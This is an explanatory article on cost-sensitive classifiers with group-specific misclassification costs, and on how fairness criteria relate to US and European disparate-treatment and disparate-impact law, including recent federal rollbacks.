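# Group-specific misclassification costs in classifiers and the law of disparate treatment and disparate impact

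## What are cost-sensitive classification and group fairness?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. A lender uses one to decide which loan applicants to accept, whether a loan officer or a computer applies it. The lender can make two kinds of error, lending to someone who then defaults or rejecting someone who would have repaid, and one usually matters more than the other. In cost-sensitive classification, the designer assigns each kind of error a penalty, called its misclassification cost, and looks for the rule with the lowest total expected cost, which may not be the rule with the fewest errors.

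Group fairness is a family of statistical conditions on how a classifier's decisions compare across groups of people. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts decisions. A designer can combine cost-sensitive classification with group fairness by letting misclassification costs differ between groups in order to balance outcomes. This raises a legal issue because the law distinguishes explicit use of race or sex from a neutral rule that happens to burden one group.

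### Scores and calibration

Lenders usually use a model to combine an applicant's income, credit history and other information into a score p, an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. They then choose a threshold and accept everyone whose score is above it. According to the chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, optimal classifiers generally take this form.

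Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. Ŷ is 1 if the lender accepts the applicant and 0 if the lender refuses. G is the applicant's group.

A score is only usable as a probability if it is calibrated: of the people with a score of 0.7, about 70% repay. As a formula, for every score value r,

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r

A calibrated model predicts how many people will default, but not which ones. If half of all applicants repay, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a lender choose between them. Calibration does make totals predictable. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) proves that if predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with the same stakes, the decision-maker's expected gains and losses add up to the same total as the actual ones.

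A score can be calibrated over all applicants and still be wrong about each group. Among people with a score of 0.7, perhaps 80% repay in one group and 60% in another of the same size. Calibration by group rules this out by requiring P(Y = 1 | score = r, G = g) = r for every group g. Ordinary training often comes close to this, provided that group membership can be predicted from the model's inputs. *Classification* describes using a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict incomes from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. The scores were nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

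### The cost matrix and the threshold

Every decision lands in one of four cells. Statisticians call the table that counts the cases in each cell the confusion matrix. The cost matrix has the same cells and puts a price on each:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Lender accepts | true positive: 0 | false positive: c_FP |
| Lender refuses | false negative: c_FN | true negative: 0 |

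Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out how to get from such a matrix to a decision: choose whatever has the lowest expected cost for the case at hand. Take an applicant who will repay with probability p. If the lender accepts, things go wrong only when the applicant defaults, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·c_FP. If the lender refuses, the mistake lies in losing a good customer, and the expected cost is p·c_FN. Accepting is cheaper when

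(1 − p)·c_FP < p·c_FN

c_FP − p·c_FP < p·c_FN

c_FP < p·(c_FP + c_FN)

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. An applicant exactly on it costs the same either way.

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the lender predicts whichever outcome is more likely. If a false negative costs twice as much as a false positive, as it might for a public lender whose priority is to avoid turning away sound borrowers, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. For commercial lenders, a false positive usually costs more, because the principal at risk is much larger than the interest forgone. If it costs five times as much as a false negative, the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 1) = 5/6.

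In the last case, the lender should refuse an applicant with a score of 0.7, even though the applicant will probably repay, because the expected cost is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for accepting and only 0.7 for refusing. If the scores are calibrated, about 30 of 100 such applicants will default, so accepting them all costs about 150 units, while refusing them all costs about 70.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, since doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, therefore scale the costs to add up to one, weighting false positives by α and false negatives by 1 − α. The threshold is then α.

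Correct decisions can carry costs or gains of their own. Write c_ij for the cost of deciding i when the truth is j, with 1 for accept or repay and 0 for refuse or default. The general threshold, which Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) give in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, is

(c_10 − c_00) / (c_10 − c_00 + c_01 − c_11)

The formula assumes that a false positive costs more than a true negative and that a false negative costs more than a true positive. Elkan points out that if only one of these conditions fails, either accepting everyone or refusing everyone minimizes cost.

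Elkan also warns about bookkeeping errors in cost matrices, using the German credit dataset, a standard test set of 1,000 loan applicants. Its matrix assigns a cost of 5 to accepting a bad risk, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing an applicant produces the same cash flow whether or not that person would have repaid. The matrix counts the missed profit as a cost of 1 when the bank refuses a good applicant, but omits that profit when the bank earns it. Suppose that a bank has one customer in each of the four cells. It loses 4 units overall, while a bank with four repaid loans gains 4, a difference of 8. The published matrix gives a difference of 6. This error distorts comparisons of totals but does not change the decision threshold. If the profit is entered as a cost of −1 and both refusals as 0, the threshold is still 5/(5 + 1), or 5/6.

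Costs may also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank screens card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment is worth $20 if it stops a fraud and costs $20 if it annoys an honest customer. By the general formula, the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is 96%.

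The scikit-learn example *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the documentation of a widely used programming library, shows how much the threshold matters in practice. A model trained on the German credit data with the default threshold of 0.5 had a cost of 232 on applicants held back for testing. Searching for the threshold with the lowest cost reduced this to 134. The resulting rule was to refuse anyone with more than a 2% estimated chance of being a bad risk, far stricter than the theoretical threshold of 1/6 for costs of 5 to 1. (The documentation gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, but that is the ratio of the costs.) The formula is exact for true probabilities, but with a thousand applicants and a model of uncertain calibration, the best threshold found on the data can be far from the theoretical one.

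### Error rates

The group criteria compare a handful of rates, all of which come from the confusion matrix. Suppose that a lender decides on 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repays | 48 | 32 |
| Accepted, defaults | 6 | 9 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 34 | 51 |
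| Acceptance rate | 54% | 41% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |
| Precision | 89% | 78% |

The acceptance rate, P(Ŷ = 1), is the share of applicants the lender accepts. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share accepted among those who would repay, 48 of 60 in group A. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share accepted among those who would default, 6 of 40. Precision, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of accepted applicants who repay, 48 of 54. A real lender can fill in only the first two rows, because nobody finds out whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

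### The group fairness criteria

Demographic parity asks for equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender in the table fails it, at 54% against 41%.

Equality of opportunity asks for equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This criterion comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and the lender passes it.

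Predictive equality asks for equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Equalized odds, also from Hardt and colleagues, asks for both at once:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The meaning of "positive" varies across this literature, so readers have to check it each time. For a lender, a false positive is a loan to somebody who defaults, which the applicant may at first welcome. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines predictive equality for courts that decide whether to detain defendants before trial. There, the positive decision is detention, and a false positive is a detained defendant who would not have committed a violent crime. Much of the public argument about fair algorithms began with that kind of error. Columbia University's *Machine learning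 lecture slides* (2020) summarise the news organisation ProPublica's finding that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, had a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

Demographic parity is the simplest of the criteria and the easiest to satisfy with bad decisions. In an example from the Columbia slides, half the people in each of two groups would repay a loan. The lender accepts exactly those people in one group and decides by coin toss in the other. Both groups have a 50% acceptance rate, but in the second group half of those who would repay are refused and half of those who would default get loans. Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity can rule out accurate decisions. In the table above, a lender with perfect foresight would accept 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, which demographic parity forbids. Equalized odds allows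 those decisions and rules out the coin toss.

Equalized odds relies on Y, so if the record of who "repaid" or "reoffended" reflects past injustice, equal error rates measured against that record are worth little. Another objection is that when repayment rates differ between groups, even the best possible predictor will usually have unequal error rates, so equalizing them makes some decisions worse than necessary. *Classification* answers that unequal error rates at least show who is harmed by the mistakes and give the decision-maker a reason to collect better data.

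Nor can a lender have all of these properties together. Let b be the share of a group that would repay. Then

acceptance rate = TPR·b + FPR·(1 − b)

precision = TPR·b / (TPR·b + FPR·(1 − b))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds both groups share the same TPR and FPR, so a difference in b passes straight through to the acceptance rates, unless TPR equals FPR and the decisions have nothing to do with repayment. Precision differs as well, unless the lender never accepts a defaulter or never accepts anyone who repays. That is why the table shows 54% against 41% and 89% against 78% although the error rates match exactly. Where groups differ in b, somebody has to choose between the criteria, and the mathematics gives no help with the choice.

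Exact equality is too much to expect with finite data, so in practice designers accept a tolerance. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, count a classifier as fair if the gap between the groups' rates is no larger than a chosen δ. In the table, the gap in acceptance rates is 13 percentage points. Others use the ratio of the rates, which here is 41/54, or 0.76. The four-fifths rule, a US screening rule, would flag this ratio because it is just below 0.8.

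Group-specific costs are misclassification costs that depend on the applicant's group as well as on the kind of error. Each group g has its own false-positive cost, c_FP(g), and false-negative cost, c_FN(g), and therefore its own threshold, c_FP(g) / (c_FP(g) + c_FN(g)). *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) starts from the thresholds that a fairness criterion requires and chooses each group's costs to produce them.

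## What do disparate treatment and disparate impact mean in law?

American discrimination law recognizes two wrongs. An employer or lender commits disparate treatment by treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, for instance by demanding a higher score from women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice, such as giving everyone the same test, disproportionately burdens a protected group without adequate justification.

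The statute determines whether a court will hear disparate treatment claims, disparate impact claims, or both. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and Title VI covers programmes that receive federal money. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing and home loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers credit of every kind. Courts developed both doctrines mainly in Title VII cases.

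### Disparate treatment

Under Title VII, an employer may not refuse to hire, dismiss or otherwise discriminate against a person because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991, a worker has only had to show that one of these attributes was a motivating factor in the decision, even if other factors also counted. An employer therefore can't excuse using race on the grounds that it was only one of two hundred inputs.

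Disparate treatment requires intent, but not ill will. The water department of Los Angeles made its female employees pay more into the pension fund than men, because women live longer on average. That generalization was true, and sex was a predictive feature in the statistical sense. The Supreme Court still held in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) that the department had violated Title VII, because the statute protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man.

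Few employers admit to using race or sex, so plaintiffs usually prove intent indirectly, with evidence that the employer treated comparable people better or kept changing its explanation, or with statistics. An employer who picks a neutral criterion in order to keep a group out also commits disparate treatment. The doctrine protects everyone equally, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the extra burden that some lower courts had placed on plaintiffs from majority groups.

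### Disparate impact

The second doctrine, disparate impact, comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

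Government lawyers now dispute what *Griggs* stands for. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers to the executive branch, the Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that impact liability is properly a device for catching hidden intent. It notes that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the written test on the day Title VII took effect. The history is suggestive, but the Court did not rely on it. The Court accepted the finding of no intent and still ruled against the company.

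*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988) extended disparate impact doctrine beyond tests. Clara Watson, a black employee of the bank, lost four promotions to white colleagues chosen by supervisors who used their own judgement and had no formal criteria. The Court held that employees can bring impact claims against such discretionary decisions too. An employer therefore can't avoid the doctrine by replacing a test with a supervisor's judgement, and nothing in the Court's reasoning would exempt a scoring model.

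In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had relied on the contrast between the company's cannery jobs, held mostly by nonwhite workers, and its other jobs, held mostly by white workers. The Court said that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice behind a disparity, because employers who had to defend raw imbalances would adopt quotas. It also left plaintiffs with the burden of persuading the court that the employer's justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and moved that burden to employers, but kept the requirement to identify a practice.

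For housing, the leading case is *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A nonprofit group complained that Texas was directing tax credits for low-income housing to mostly black inner-city areas rather than white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The majority said that a plaintiff must show a robust causal link between a policy and the disparity, and that defendants must have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies. It warned that without such limits the doctrine would push defendants towards racial quotas and raise serious constitutional questions.

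### The steps of an impact claim

Suppose an employer scores job applicants with a model and gets the same results as the lender in the earlier table, hiring 54 people from group A and 41 from group B.

First, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. If the employer uses both a model and interviews, the plaintiff has to work out which one produced the disparity. However, the 1991 Act treats the whole process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs probably qualifies, although a plaintiff could also challenge a single input or the threshold.

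The burden then moves to the employer, who must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define either phrase. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, the usual way to meet the burden is a validation study, for example one showing that people with higher scores do better work. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study, depending on its type. In the Office's view, an employer need only show that the practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. An employer using a score that predicts job performance only moderately well would nearly always win under the Office's standard, but would often lose under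 the Guidelines.

If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact. This is the step that bears most directly on the design of classifiers, because a developer can usually train many models for the same task. Assume, as in the German credit data, that a false positive costs 5 and a false negative costs 1. The results of the employer's model and two rivals might look like this:

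| | Current model | Rival 1 | Rival 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired from group A | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| Hired from group B | 41 | 45 | 47 |
| Bad hires (cost 5 each) | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Good applicants refused (cost 1 each) | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Total cost | 95 | 93 | 105 |

An employer who knows about the first alternative model and refuses it is in a weak position, since that model costs less than the current one and has a smaller gap. The second alternative narrows the gap further but costs about 11% more than the current model. The Office of Legal Counsel would reject it, because in its view an alternative must be equally effective, including in cost. The words "equally effective" are not in the statute, and the office adds them in square brackets when it quotes the provision.

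Its authority for them is *Wards Cove* and a part of the *Watson* opinion that only four justices joined. But the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. That leaves *Watson* and older cases. In one of these, *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court had asked only whether another device would also serve the employer's legitimate interest in good work. The size of the loss an employer must accept is therefore open to argument. The size of the loss an alternative causes also depends on the cost matrix. If the two errors cost the same, the second rival is only about 6% worse than the current model, with 37 errors against 35. An employer who chooses the costs therefore partly decides which alternatives look equally effective.

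### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparity that calls for justification. The employer in the example has a ratio of 0.76 and would need to hire 44 people from group B to reach 80%, since 80% of 54 is 43.2.

The four-fifths rule is a crude screening rule because it ignores sample size. Selection rates of 54% and 41% give a ratio of 0.76 however many people apply. With 100 applicants in each group, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the two or three that courts usually look for before they rule out chance. With 1,000 in each group, it is 5.8 standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance. A company with 10,000 applicants in each group that hires 60% of one and 50% of the other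 passes with a ratio of 0.83, even though the gap is 14 standard errors. Under the guidelines, agencies may act on a smaller difference that is statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers.

The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.98, but the employer rejects the second group at twice the rate of the first.

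A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate does not by itself prove a violation, because the employer may still justify the practice, and an employer above that threshold can still be liable. Training a model until the ratio reaches 0.8 therefore satisfies only an agency's rule of thumb for employment. Lenders can rely on it even less, since the guidelines do not cover credit.

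### Treatment parity and impact parity

Computer scientists have borrowed the legal vocabulary for two technical properties. A model has treatment parity if it does not take the protected attribute as an input at decision time. It has impact parity if it satisfies demographic parity, exactly or within a set tolerance. An auditor can check treatment parity by reading the list of inputs and impact parity by comparing decision rates across groups. A court also has to ask why the designer chose the rule and whether it is justified, which neither check can establish.

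A model with treatment parity can break the law in two ways. A lender commits disparate treatment if it replaces race with postcodes in its model because it wants fewer black borrowers. A model can also have an unlawful disparate impact. Griggs v. Duke Power became the standard example because the company's intelligence test took no account of race but disproportionately excluded black applicants.

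Some models use a protected attribute lawfully. ECOA prohibits age discrimination but lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system if they don't count it against applicants aged 62 or over. Title VII lets employers consider sex, religion or national origin, but never race, in the few jobs where the attribute is a genuine occupational requirement.

Equal outcomes don't guarantee legality either. Connecticut once used a written test to screen candidates for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of black candidates passed, against 80% of white candidates. The state compensated for this at the next stage and ultimately promoted 23% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the final figures were no defence to claims by the black candidates whom the test had eliminated. An employer who evens out the rates by holding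 people of different races to different standards also risks claims of disparate treatment.

Many lawful practices fail impact parity. A hospital that hires only licensed nurses may select men and women at very different rates, but the licence is plainly related to the job. Title VII also expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct a workforce imbalance.

### The federal rollback

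On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, to review pending cases and past settlements that rest on it, and to repeal Title VI regulations that provide for it. An executive order binds agencies but cannot change a statute or a Supreme Court precedent, so its effect in each field depends on the legal basis for disparate-impact liability there.

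The change is greatest under Title VI, where impact liability existed only in regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its own Title VI regulations with immediate effect on 10 December 2025. Private plaintiffs can't take over enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

In employment law, the disparate-impact doctrine is part of the statute, Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 declared unconstitutional the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. But Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note for employers, points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*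 (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. A worker must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can go to court even if the agency declines to act.

The EEOC has nonetheless changed its priorities. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* describes an enforcement plan that favours treatment claims over impact claims, and reports that the agency has rescinded its separate guidelines on affirmative action. The EEOC is moving more slowly on the selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. By October 2026 it had sent their withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January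 2027, and left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The government's personnel office has already stopped applying them and removed references to them from its hiring regulations on 31 July, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

Disparate impact claims in housing rest on *Inclusive Communities*. In January 2026 the housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed to delete its regulations on discriminatory effects and leave the question to the courts. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for such effects, because the precedent stands even without the regulations. The precedent also covers mortgage lenders.

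Disparate impact is most contested in non-housing credit. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, referred to an "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes the test and states that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some small-business lending, which the Fair Housing Act does not cover.

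The rule faces two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a community-lending group, and two firms that test lenders' models for disparities, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington on 27 May. They argue that the bureau exceeded its statutory authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts development groups filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

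There are arguments for and against reading ECOA to allow disparate impact claims. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court looked for statutory language about the consequences of actions, and ECOA has no phrase as plain as those in Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. Even the old regulation relied on the legislative history. But some courts have accepted impact claims under ECOA, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Applicants may still sue lenders under ECOA and ask a court to reject the bureau's interpretation. Even if they succeed, a lender may escape liability for what it did while that interpretation was in force, because the Act protects creditors who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

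The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of ECOA, went further in August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* announced that the agency would no longer bring impact claims in any context and abandoned the theory that discrimination can be an unfair practice under general consumer law. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the vote was 2–0, and the commission stopped monitoring and enforcing three earlier settlements with car dealers. The statement is nonbinding and does not override any federal, state or local law.

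Several states are moving the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on 17 September 2026 that federal and state protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to block (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

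### The arguments over the rollback

Like the mortgage lenders, the administration mainly argues that liability for disparities makes adjusting the numbers the safest course for employers and lenders, and that this means making decisions because of race. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that the government may not pressure private firms into discrimination that it could not practise itself. It draws on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) and on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited one part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

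Former leaders of the federal employment agencies have replied that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence and that the majority in *Ricci* reconciled the two doctrines in its own way, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They also object to the presumption that selection procedures are job-related. The statute supports this objection, since Congress put the burden of showing job-relatedness on the employer in 1991.

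The strength of the pressure towards quotas depends on how well the defences work. An employer who can prove that a test predicts performance doesn't need to adjust anything. The FTC argues, citing judicial dissents and legal scholarship, that the defence gives little protection in practice and that cautious firms behave as if they had no defence. These sources show that critics hold this view, but they don't measure how often firms balance their numbers by group.

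The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if the motive is to alter the racial balance. Yet it keeps the last step of a disparate impact claim, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally good practice with a smaller disparity. An employer who switches to the first rival model in the table to comply with that step would be acting on a motive that the office treats as discriminatory.

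Another argument for the rollback is that almost everything has a disparate impact on somebody, which lets officials pick their targets. The FTC cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification, drawn from a real case, that had no disparate impact on any group. She had not had to pay. Her challenge shows that the first step of a claim filters out very little, so most of the filtering has to happen at the second and third steps. The administration and its critics disagree about how strict those steps should be.

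The FTC also objects to the statistics. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not record race, so investigators estimate it from surnames and addresses. The agency cites criticism that this method has high error rates for minorities. This is a weakness in consumer credit cases, but it matters much less in employment and mortgage lending, where many companies collect data on race directly.

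Finally, the FTC argues that disparate treatment is enough, because judges have long experience of recognizing when a neutral reason is a pretext. That experience helps when someone is hiding a motive, but a developer who trains a model to minimize cost and never thinks about race has no motive to hide, even if the model refuses good applicants from one group for no useful reason. In such cases, disparate treatment claims can't replace the disparate impact claims lost in the rollback, which matters to anyone who thinks the result wrongs those applicants.

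Supporters of the old rules point to persistent disparities. Rouzer cites a report by New York's attorney general, which found that applicants of colour were refused mortgages more often than white applicants regardless of credit score, income or loan size. A gap that remains after adjusting for these factors is a reason to investigate. But it could come from intentional discrimination, an unjustified rule or a factor missing from the data, so it does not by itself show that disparate-impact liability would close it.

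### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law and the UK's Equality Act 2010 draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute. In Britain, the motive for the treatment is irrelevant. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, who was 61, had to pay, while his wife, who was the same age, did not. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. By the same reasoning, a British lender whose model relied on a perfect stand-in for sex would discriminate directly, whatever its purpose.

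Defendants generally can't justify direct discrimination by showing that it is accurate or saves money, although there are specific exceptions, and direct age discrimination can be justified more broadly. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule strictly to statistical prediction in the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, when it ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data.

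Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. The claimant shows that a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and the defendant must then justify the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Courts consider less harmful alternatives as part of that test, so the claimant doesn't have to prove one in a separate step. Neither system has a numerical threshold like four-fifths. Legislation in both places expressly prohibits indirect discrimination in employment and in many services, so a European regulator could stop bringing cases but could not abolish the claim by reinterpreting the law.

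## How do group-specific costs change who is accepted?

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that the lender's scores are calibrated by group and take only four values:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 people | 10 people |
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 |
| Expected to repay | 60 | 43 |

The last row gives each group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, and the lender accepts 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. The lender should expect 51 errors in 200 decisions, and no other rule based on these scores has a lower expected number. But group B's acceptance rate is half of group A's, which is below the four-fifths mark.

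Now suppose the lender decides that in group B a false negative costs twice as much as a false positive. Nothing changes for group A, but group B's threshold falls to 1/3, so its 30 people with a score of 0.4 get loans too.

| | Group A | Group B, equal costs | Group B, false negatives cost double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repays | 48 | 23 | 35 |
| Accepted, defaults | 12 | 7 | 25 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 12 | 20 | 8 |
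| Refused, would have defaulted | 28 | 50 | 32 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 53% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12% | 44% |
| Share of accepted who default | 20% | 23% | 42% |

Of the 30 new borrowers, 12 repay and 18 default. The lender therefore avoids 12 errors but makes 18 new ones, which raises the total from 51 to 57. Under the lender's new costs, the decisions about group B still cost less in total, at 25 + 2 × 8 = 41 units compared with 7 + 2 × 20 = 47 under the old threshold. The scores and their calibration are unchanged.

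The lender now accepts 30 people from group B with a score of 0.4 and refuses 20 people from group A with the same score. A single threshold avoids this and, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, satisfies one important idea of equality, that everyone should meet the same standard. A defender of group-specific costs can reply that under the single threshold, people who would repay had an 80% chance of a loan in group A and a 53% chance in group B. Both complaints are accurate. When base rates differ, a lender usually can't give equal treatment both to people with the same score and to people who would behave the same way.

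### Why the criteria conflict

The new costs achieve demographic parity and come within two percentage points of equality of opportunity, but they do not achieve predictive equality. Applicants who would default used to be 18 percentage points more likely to get a loan if they were in group A, and are now 14 points more likely to get one if they are in group B. Precision was nearly equal in the two groups but has fallen to 58% in group B, compared with 80% in group A.

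The formula for precision already implies that groups with different base rates can't usually have both equal error rates and equal precision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the same relation into an identity that shows how large the imbalance must be. If p is a group's base rate and PPV is the precision, then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · TPR

For group A, the identity gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3, as in the table. If group B had the same precision and true positive rate, its false positive rate would have to be (43/57) × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15, about half of group A's.

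The identity explains much of the dispute over the COMPAS risk score. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found that precision was about equal for the two groups at every cutoff from 4 upwards on the ten-point scale. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants. The true positive rate was also higher for black defendants, which brought the ratio to nearly two. Some critics of the ProPublica analysis wanted a cutoff of 7 rather than 4, but the imbalance persisted at 7. A cutoff of 7 is also hard to reconcile with published estimates that, in this setting, a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Under the threshold formula, those estimates imply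 labelling people high risk at a probability of reoffending between 28% and 6%.

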